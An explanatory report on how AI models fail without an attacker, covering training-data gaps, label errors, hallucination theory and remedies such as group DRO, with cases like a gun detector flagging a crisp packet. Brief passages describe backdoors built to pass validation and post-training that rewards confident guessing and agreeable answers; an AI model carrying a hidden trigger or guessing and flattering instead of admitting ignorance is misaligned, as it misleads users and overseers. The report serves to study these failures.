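# How AI models fail without an attacker: training data gaps, drift and engineering mistakes

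## What it means for a model to fail without an attacker

An AI model is a program that bases its answers on patterns in examples rather than on rules a person wrote. It can give harmful or useless answers even when nobody has tampered with it or tried to fool it. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software was scanning the cameras of Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when it flagged sixteen-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of Doritos, as possibly armed. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and school safety staff cancelled it within two minutes, according to the timeline in The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer anyway. Body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching students, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

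A model fails without an attacker when it produces a harmful or useless output that nobody set out to cause. Omnilert's output that evening is an example, since no account mentions anyone painting the bag to look like a pistol or slipping bad pictures into the training data.

A convenient list of causes comes from computer security. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, hosts the AI Exchange, an open guide that more than 170 experts write together. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* gives five main reasons why a model behaves in unwanted ways:

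- The training data were insufficient or incorrect.
- The model has gone stale, or drift has set in, because the world changed after training.
- Engineers made mistakes while preparing the data or building the model.
- Model outputs ended up in the training data of later models (a feedback loop).
- Somebody attacked the system.

Attacks include data poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data), evasion (crafting an input that the model will misread) and prompt injection (putting instructions into text that a language model will process). This report covers the other four causes and discusses attacks only for comparison.

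The list doesn't include frequencies, so it can't be used to tell which causes are common. The causes also overlap, since a feedback loop does its damage by making training data incorrect. A model can also be wrong when none of these causes is present. Some camera frames are too blurred for anyone to read, and even a well-built model will misjudge some of them. The OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges elsewhere in the same guide that models generalise from examples, so being wrong is "part of the game".

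The useful test of failure is how a system's output affects the people who receive it, so a system can work as designed and still fail. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that Omnilert maintained its system "operated as designed" at Kenwood. In a narrow sense this may well be true, since the software flagged a possible gun and passed the image to people. But a design can include a large number of false alarms.

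### How a model learns, and how engineers test it

Training starts from examples. For a gun detector, each example is an image with a label attached, "gun" or "no gun". The model turns the image into a probability, and a formula called the loss converts that probability into a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gave the label 90% pays 0.11, one that gave it 50% pays 0.69, and one that gave it 1% pays 4.61. Training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often millions or billions of them) in many small steps, each of which aims to lower the average:

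average loss = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n]

The model learns only what lowers this average. The formula measures how well the model's outputs agree with the labels, even when the labels are wrong. Unless engineers add weights, it also counts every picture equally, regardless of importance, so a thousand easy pictures of empty corridors count a thousand times as much as one picture of a pistol.

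A low average error on the training examples proves little by itself, because a large model can memorise them. Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the finished model on those. If it gets 950 of 1,000 held-out examples right, its accuracy is 95%, with a margin of sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way.

This figure is a reliable forecast only if the cases the model receives in use resemble the test cases in kind and proportion. Since engineers usually take the test set from the same collection as the training set, this means the deployment distribution must match the training distribution.

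Suppose 2% of a model's test images were taken at night, and the model is right on 96% of daytime images but only 50% of night images. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. If the model is then installed at a site where 20% of the footage is from night-time, its accuracy drops to about 87%, even though its parameters haven't changed. The model was just as weak on night images during testing, but there were too few of them to lower the overall score much.

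The condition can break in other ways, and in each case the test score is calculated correctly but is a misleading forecast of how the model will perform in real use. The inputs may change after the test, or the right answers to them may change. The labels may be wrong in the same way in both the training and test sets, so that the model scores well by repeating the error. The test data may contain leakage, a clue to the answer that won't be available in real use. Or the software that prepares live inputs may do it differently from the software that prepared the training examples, which engineers call training–serving skew.

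### Measuring errors

Accuracy is a poor measure when the thing to detect is rare. Because guns are rare in schools, a gun detector that never raises an alarm is almost always correct, but it is useless. Engineers and doctors use more specific measures.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 10 show a gun. A detector flags 9 of those 10 and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases it does not flag, is 9,890 out of 9,990, or about 99%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

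A detector's positive predictive value can fall sharply even when its sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. If guns appear in one image in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the same detector's positive predictive value falls below 1%. Baltimore County's system seems to have been operating roughly in this range. Maryland's inspector general for education found that fewer than 1% of the alerts there required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' lawsuit describes the finding as more than 99% false positives. The two measures are probably close, but they are not quite the same, because correctly detecting a police officer's holstered pistol would not require a police response.

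The specificity behind such a figure may still be very high. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that is about one false alarm per camera every two years. A single camera therefore almost never raises a false alarm, even though nearly every alarm that reaches the staff is false.

Operators can adjust this trade-off by changing the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more guns but also flags more harmless objects, such as crisp packets. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", which is an argument for a low threshold. That argument is reasonable as long as the people who receive the alarms know how often they are false.

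Sensitivity also depends on which cases are counted. In January 2025, Omnilert's software raised no alarm before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. The company's chief executive said the weapon had not been visible to the cameras, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. If so, this case would be a miss if the test covered all armed people entering schools, but it would be left out of a test on images of visible guns.

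The last measure is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 cases a 20% probability each, about 40 should turn out to be real. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating, according to the students' complaint, on which no court has ruled. If that rating is reported correctly and the system was well calibrated, about nine in ten alerts rated 90% should have been real. If at most 1% of all alerts were real, alerts with that rating could have made up only about 1.1% of the total. Either such ratings were very rare, or the 90% should not be read as a probability.

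### From raw data to the user's screen

Building a detector starts with footage. People choose images from it and label them. Code crops and resizes the images and converts them to numbers. Engineers set some aside for testing and train a model on the rest, and somebody decides whether the test score is good enough for release. After release, a second piece of code prepares live frames and the model scores them.

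*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how alerts above a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who pass them to school security personnel, who decide whether to involve the police. At Kenwood, the model's mistake had already been corrected when the principal made her report, so much of the harm arose in the steps after the model's alert. This fits the rule in the engineering primer of OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* that the model is not the system.

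In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The label is whatever token came next in the text, so developers don't have to pay people to write labels, but it's possible that nobody has checked them. Where the text repeats a popular falsehood, predicting the falsehood lowers the loss.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward signal often comes from human preferences, directly or through a second model that imitates them.

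The company that builds a product on the model then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that precedes each user's conversation. Many products also search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's input, so that the model can answer from material that was not in its training data. Serving software runs the model, uses the probabilities it assigns to pick each token, applies filters and sends the text to the screen. All of these parts contribute to the one fluent answer that the user sees.

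The four causes enter the two routes at different points:

| Cause | In a gun detector | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or incorrect training data | The collection lacks night footage; a labeller marks a phone as a gun | The pretraining text lacks a subject or repeats an error; example answers or the reward signal favour a bad habit |
| Staleness and drift | Cameras, clothing or lighting change after release | Facts change after the training text ends; the document collection ages |
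| Engineering mistakes | Code prepares live frames differently from training images; somebody sets the wrong threshold | A filter deletes good text; a system prompt contains a bad instruction; serving software picks tokens wrongly |
| Feedback loops | Staff review only flagged images, and their verdicts become the next labels | Model-written text spreads on the web and enters the next pretraining set |

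### Accident and attack

An attacker could introduce faults in nearly all of these places. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* lists data, code, configuration and parameters as the parts of a development environment that attackers may manipulate, and an engineer can damage any of them by accident. If a labeller marks a phone as a gun, the wrong label changes the average loss by the same amount and produces the same model, whether the labeller was careless or malicious.

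Many defences work against both attacks and accidental failures. One is to limit what a model can do. An assistant that summarises email only needs permission to read messages. With read-only access, it can't send spam for an intruder or an embarrassing reply by mistake. The OWASP AI Exchange gives both reasons for this control. Repeated testing after release, which the guide calls continuous validation, catches some attacks as well as ordinary decay in performance. Other measures address only one of the two problems. Decoy databases lure intruders, for example, and clearer labelling instructions reduce honest mistakes but do little to stop a labeller who lies.

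The main difference between an accidental fault and one planted by an attacker is whether ordinary testing can find it. An attacker who can train a backdoor into a model, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that such attacks are often designed to pass validation. Nobody designs an accidental fault to evade tests, so more testing on real cases does find it, at a rate that depends on how common it is. If a fault appears in 1% of real uses, the chance that 300 randomly chosen uses all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in normal traffic, testers will miss it however many normal cases they draw.

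This advantage is easy to overstate. The calculation assumes that testers draw cases from real use and know the correct answer for each one. A test set from the same collection as the training data has the same gaps, so testing on it will miss an accidental failure that falls into one of them, just as it would miss a backdoor.

### Telling the cause from the symptom

People who investigate a failure start from the output, but the same output can have many causes. At Kenwood, even the immediate trigger is in dispute. The inspector general found that Allen's hand movement set off the alert, whereas an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, as The Baltimore Banner reports. Both explanations are about the image, and neither establishes why the model detected a gun in it. The training images may have included too few people holding shiny packets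 in poor light, some labels may have been wrong, or the live video may have been more compressed than the training images. It may also have been the kind of error that a good model with a low threshold makes every day.

Language models make this harder, because a sentence with a faulty origin reads like any other. According to four unnamed sources, a US military analyst asked a chatbot in 2026 about a Chinese ship's cargo, and it falsely concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which summarises CNN's reporting, says aircraft were already in the air when officials traced the claim to the chatbot and halted the boarding. The chatbot had drawn on classified and public material. Its error could have come from a misleading document, a habit of guessing learned in post-training or a gap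 in the model's knowledge, and each would need a different fix.

Companies often describe the symptom of a failure without giving its cause. When Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled over 3,800 cars in 2026 because they might enter closed freeway construction zones, it referred to "an area of improvement" (Engadget, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). That phrase could describe missing training examples or a bug in the planning code. A repair partly tests the diagnosis, and it may not work. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator was investigating whether Waymo's cars were still running school-bus stop signs after a 2025 software recall (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

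The more reliable method is to change one part at a time. Engineers can run the failed input through the previous model, then through the current model with the old system prompt, then with the uncompressed image, and see which change removes the error. This works only if they kept the old parts, so the OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to version models, prompts, retrieval sources and thresholds together, and to record the exact configuration with every test result. Often no single team has all the parts, because one company runs the model while another writes the prompt and supplies the documents.

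## What happens when the training data leave something out

A data gap is a group, situation or fact that appears too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it. Gaps often go unnoticed because rare cases barely affect a model's average score, as with the night-time images in the earlier example.

### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose 95% of test cases come from group A, where a model is wrong 2% of the time, and 5% come from group B, where it is wrong 30% of the time. Its overall error rate looks good:

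0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

If group B makes up 40% of the model's actual users, the overall error rate becomes 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 30% = 13.2%.

Training has the same weakness because it also minimises an average. Cutting group A's error from 2% to 1% lowers the average by 0.95 percentage points, as much as cutting group B's error by 19 points would. If a model is too small to do well on both groups, training will mostly improve it on A.

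Large models have enough parameters to fit every training example, so they don't have to trade accuracy on one group against another, but they can still fail on new cases from a rare group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds placed on backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, and a model can memorise those 56 without learning from them what a waterbird looks like. A standard model classified every training image correctly and got 97.3% of test images right, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

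Error rates for small groups are also hard to measure. A random test of 1,000 cases would contain about 50 from group B, so an observed error rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### Measured gaps in face analysis and medical imaging

The best-known audit of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, dates from 2017, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that labelled faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) explains that existing test collections contained too few dark-skinned women to reveal a problem. Dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in one such collection, a US government benchmark called IJB-A. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist decided the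 final skin-type labels.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value. But they appear to be the share of each group that the product got wrong, because their average, weighted by group size, equals the overall error rate.

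The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test. Microsoft's was 6.3%, but it would have been about 2.2% on IJB-A's mix of people if its error rate in each group had stayed the same. Checking gender or skin color alone would also have understated the problem. Face++ was wrong on 21.3% of women and 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but on 34.5% of darker-skinned women.

Missing training data probably caused these errors, but we can't be certain because the companies didn't disclose what they had trained on. Poorer photographs from some countries could also have caused them, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else, although only 91 of the portraits showed lighter-skinned people. They also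 noted that the errors might come from face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were correlated with skin colour and rare in the training data.

The *Gender Shades* researchers knew which groups to compare. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied groups that the labels don't distinguish, a problem it called hidden stratification. Its clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set already showed one.

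A radiologist reviewed an existing model's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He then labelled the test images for drains, and the team compared the model's AUC on the two groups. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. The model performed worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and would benefit most from a warning.

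A model can do badly on a subgroup for reasons other than rarity. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same team found that a model had an AUC of 0.98 on metal implants, which made up just 11% of abnormal cases, because metal is easy to see. Its AUC was 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the original labels had missed many cases. Collecting more images with the same poor labels might not have helped much.

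More recent work suggests that the size of these gaps varies greatly between tasks. In a test on 6,800 eye images in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), the share of retinopathy cases that the model missed differed by 43 percentage points between people aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, and by 3 points between the sexes. On 32,259 skin images, the gaps by age and sex were under 2 points. That comparison didn't cover skin colour, and a 2026 review, *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, still lists lower accuracy on darker skin as a weakness of dermatology systems trained largely on images of light-skinned people. It also warns that models from well-resourced academic centres may do poorly in community hospitals with different equipment.

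### When a language model lacks a fact

For a language model, a gap in the training data can be as small as one person's birthday. Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary pretraining produces them even if the training text contains no errors.

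The argument uses a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that person's birthday. So 20% is a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will concern someone whose birthday is not in the training text.

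A base model (a model after pretraining but before post-training) learns to continue text the way its training data does, and in that data "was born on" is usually followed by a date. The model therefore gives a date even when the person's birthday is missing from the training data, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If 20% of the birthdays it is asked for are missing and it gets the rest right, its error rate should be close to 20%.

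The theorem makes this precise. With N training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives its higher-scoring statements and the total they have in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

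The correction terms can make the guaranteed error rate much lower than the singleton rate. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 7.7% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The singleton rate is the share of statements, not people, that appear only once. If 200 people are mentioned once each and 40 celebrities are mentioned 20 times each, most of the people are mentioned only once, but the singleton rate is only 20%.

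The paper derives this from a more general result, that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The argument uses a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take the quiz by marking a statement "true" whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the quiz, but the model generates any falsehood it marks "true" with a probability of more than 1/E. The model's rate of false output is therefore at least twice the share of the quiz made up of falsehoods it marks "true".

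The quiz also goes wrong when a true statement falls below the threshold. A calibrated model must still give the statements below the threshold as much total probability as the training text does. Almost all of it goes to falsehoods, because they far outnumber the true statements. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives:

error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − (number of true statements / E) − δ

The quiz is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, but close to guesswork for birthdays the model hasn't read about.

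### What the theorem assumes

The singleton theorem assumes that facts have no pattern, so that every possible answer is equally likely beforehand, and that there is only one way to write each fact. It also assumes that users' questions come in the same proportions as the training examples, and that those examples contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if some of these assumptions fail, for instance if the training text contains falsehoods.

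Calibration is the assumption that matters most. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it imitates its training text very badly, so δ is large and the bound no longer guarantees anything. This is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The products people use have also been through post-training, which can make a model less calibrated in this sense and more truthful.

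The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. Web pages, CVs and other papers also tend to repeat the titles of books and articles, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database does.

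The first version of the argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), also used different mathematics. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of the bounds in that paper becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one makes an assumption about how probability is spread over those statements. The newer theorem, as the calculation above shows, gets tighter as the number of examples grows.

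This problem should be worse in languages with little written text. A fact that appears on a thousand English pages may appear once in Icelandic, or not at all. Models can transfer some knowledge between languages, so the singleton rate within a single language would probably overstate the gap. The theorem doesn't cover this transfer, so developers have to measure the effect in each language.

### Why guessing survives post-training

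Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Kalai and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that common tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses.

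The 2026 paper tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with four models including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The paper reports that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but its correct answers also fell from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would therefore rank the more reliable version lower. The same thing happened with the other three models.

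They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. With the rules stated, the consistency check raised every model's score at every penalty they tried. But when the penalty was zero, they used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining, so that gain is little evidence for the value of admitting ignorance.

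I'd treat the claim about incentives as plausible but not proven.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise one way of reducing errors, but it doesn't show that this is why developers release models that guess. Even when the models were told the scoring rules, all four scored below zero with penalties of three or nine points and no consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

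*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations besides the statistical one. One is that post-training rewards answers that human raters like, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. The other is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable "ground truth" function on every input. The proof seems to contradict OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. The disagreement is probably about definitions, since "I don't know" doesn't match the correct answer but isn't false.

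Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) reports a test of 57 language models, each given 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed to answer "NA". Overall, 33.6% of the responses classified the invented species anyway. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GPT-5-nano did slightly better than the larger GPT-5, so abstaining doesn't seem to require the largest models. But a model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score, so these rates have to be read alongside results on real species.

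### Collecting data, reweighting and group DRO

The most direct remedy is to collect more examples of whatever is missing. This can be expensive for rare cases. If a condition affects 0.5% of patients, a random sample needs about 200,000 patients to include 1,000 with the condition. Hospitals can reduce the cost by searching their records for the condition, if it has been recorded. New data also help only if the model can generalize from them. A thousand night-time images can improve a gun detector on night scenes it has never seen, but a model can't predict a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it is trained on.

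Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples already in the data. In the example with groups A and B, counting each B case 19 times gives both groups equal influence. Reweighting adds no new information about B, though, and it has little effect on a large model that already fits every B example, because there is almost no loss left to multiply.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains for the worst-off group. If L₁ to Lₘ are the average losses on m groups, it looks for the parameters that minimise:

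max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

Ordinary training on the two groups minimises 0.95 × L_A + 0.05 × L_B, whereas group DRO minimises whichever of L_A and L_B is larger. When L_B is larger, only improvements on B reduce the quantity being minimised. Group DRO also protects against changes in the mix of users, since no mix of the two groups can have a higher average loss than the worse group.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on the bird photographs, on celebrity photographs (is the person's hair blond or dark?) and on sentence pairs (does one sentence follow from the other, contradict it or neither?). Each cell gives average test accuracy, then accuracy in the worst group:

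| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO, default settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

With default settings, group DRO helped on the birds but did almost nothing on the other two tasks. The models fitted the training data almost perfectly, so even the largest group loss was close to zero and there was little left to minimise. Stopping training early prevented this, and accuracy in the worst groups then improved greatly, though average accuracy was one to four points lower than with ordinary training. Stopping early without group DRO was not enough, and on the birds it left accuracy in the worst group at 6.7%.

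### Groups nobody has named

Reweighting and group DRO need a group label on every training example. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a chest drain, the software can't determine which losses to multiply or which images to average into L_g. The untreated patients stay inside the larger "pneumothorax" group, whose average looks fine. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes this point about medical imaging generally, where the groups that matter often don't match the information developers have.

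Some methods work with fewer labels, for instance by giving more weight to examples that were difficult for an earlier model. These can include members of a neglected group, but they can also include mislabelled examples, and giving those more weight trains the model to produce wrong answers.

The alternative is to find the groups first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of doing so. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance, but only the ones they think of. A reviewer can look for patterns in a model's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains, but may overlook a rare and dangerous subgroup with only a few test cases. Software can also cluster images by the model's internal representations. On the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and 17% of those in a cluster with many. On the bone and joint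 X-rays, clustering barely separated the subgroups.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a basic limitation of clustering. Training encourages a network to ignore details that seem irrelevant to the label, such as small differences between scanners. If those details define the failing group, the network's internal representation may no longer contain the information needed to find that group.

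A system can also abstain when an input looks unfamiliar and pass the case to a person. Engineers commonly measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation, and set a threshold beyond which the model gives no answer. This doesn't require anyone to name the group. But according to the same 2026 paper, these detectors catch stark outliers but do poorly on subtle changes in how an image was taken, even when those changes make the model less accurate. A pneumothorax without a drain might not look unfamiliar, since one in five of the test cases lacked a drain.

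Abstaining also leaves some people without an answer, and they may mostly be the people whom the training data neglected. IBM's product in *Gender Shades* reported a confidence score with each answer. Scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would have prevented some wrong answers, but it would have left darker-skinned women without an answer far more often than anyone else.

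## What happens when the training data are wrong or misleading

A model can have plenty of examples of every group and still learn the wrong thing from them. Some labels may be wrong, or the labels may be accurate but record something other than what users care about. A detector trained to predict which alerts school staff pass on to the police would learn the staff's habits, including the bad ones. The data may also contain a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. If every picture of a gun came from staged footage in one corridor, a model could score well by recognising the corridor.

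Ordinary testing often misses all three faults, because the test set usually contains them too.

### Random and systematic label errors

Random label errors do less damage than one might expect. Suppose 10% of the labels in a ten-class test are random mistakes, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Then:

measured accuracy = 0.9 × true accuracy + (0.1/9) × (1 − true accuracy)

If 10% of the test labels are randomly wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 80% of the time scores about 72%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher. Random errors in the training set also tend to cancel out, because the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image.

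Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones because the model learns to repeat them, and a test set with the same errors gives it a higher score for doing so. Suppose 5% of the images in both the training and test sets show coyotes, and every labeller called them dogs. A model that recognises the coyotes can score at most 95% on the test, while one that calls them dogs can score 100%.

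*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. Software flagged suspicious examples, and five crowd workers reviewed each one, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with its label. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 5.8% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million doodles. These were the lowest and highest rates among the ten sets, with ImageNet in between. The errors were mainly systematic, because people tend to confuse classes that look alike.

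These figures are minimums. Experts found a problem with 16% of the ImageNet images that the software had not flagged, which would put the total near 20%. They spent 67 seconds on each image, while the crowd workers spent five. But in more than half of the problem cases they found, the original label was correct and a second label also fitted, so "error" is too strong a word for many of them.

### How confident learning finds suspect labels

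The software used a method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which looks for labels that a model confidently disagrees with. In outline:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them, use it to give probabilities for the fourth, and rotate. Every example then gets its probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take all the examples with that label and average the probability the model gives to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
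3. Count an example as probably belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
4. Put the counts in a table, with the given label in the rows and the probable class in the columns. Examples whose label and probable class differ are suspects.
5. Scale each row up to the number of examples with that label, to estimate how many are wrong in total.

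Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. A picture labelled "fox" gets a probability of 0.1 for fox and 0.85 for dog, so the method counts it as a probable dog. Another picture labelled "fox" gets 0.2 for fox and 0.7 for dog. The method leaves it out of the count, even though "dog" is the model's best guess, because 0.7 is below the threshold for dogs. That threshold is higher because this model tends to give dogs higher probabilities. Without separate thresholds, the method would count too many pictures as mislabelled dogs when a model is overconfident about dogs.

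If 1,000 pictures are labeled "fox" and the method counts 600 as foxes, 30 as dogs and none as anything else, it estimates that 30/630 of the 1,000 pictures, or about 48, are really dogs.

The 2019 paper proves that the method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions. One is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, so a blurred fox is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Another is that each label is more likely to be given to examples of its own class than to examples of any other. This second condition fails if every coyote is labeled a dog, and a model trained on those labels would predict the same wrong label.

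The method raises many false alarms. Crowd workers confirmed an average of 51% of the labels it flagged across the ten test sets, but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors confident learning produces on CIFAR-10 differ from those people recognise. The method is therefore most useful for deciding which labels people should check first. Deleting everything it flags would remove many good examples, probably including unusual ones that the model most needs.

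### When label errors change which model looks best

Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it greatly changed their ranking on the 1,428 images where most crowd workers agreed on a new label. On those images, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

Such images made up only 2.9% of the test after Northcutt and colleagues had removed the ones without a clear answer. To see what would happen in noisier data, they calculated each model's accuracy on corrected labels as the share N of originally mislabelled images grew:

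accuracy = N × accuracy on mislabelled images + (1 − N) × accuracy on the rest

When scored against corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 once about 9% of the test images are mislabelled. This implies that ResNet-18's lead on the mislabelled images is about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the rest. A company with data this noisy could choose the worse model if it relied on uncorrected test scores.

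Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning systematic mistakes, and that researchers may have favoured designs that do well on the uncorrected test. Their selection of images could also explain part of the result. They used ResNet-50 to find suspect ImageNet labels and suggest replacements, and an image entered the corrected group only if people preferred the suggested label to the original. This favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and probably similar models such as ResNet-18. Relabelling a random sample of images would be a fairer test.

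### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models also have faulty answer keys. In a typical coding benchmark, a model gets a description of a software problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The test results serve as the label.

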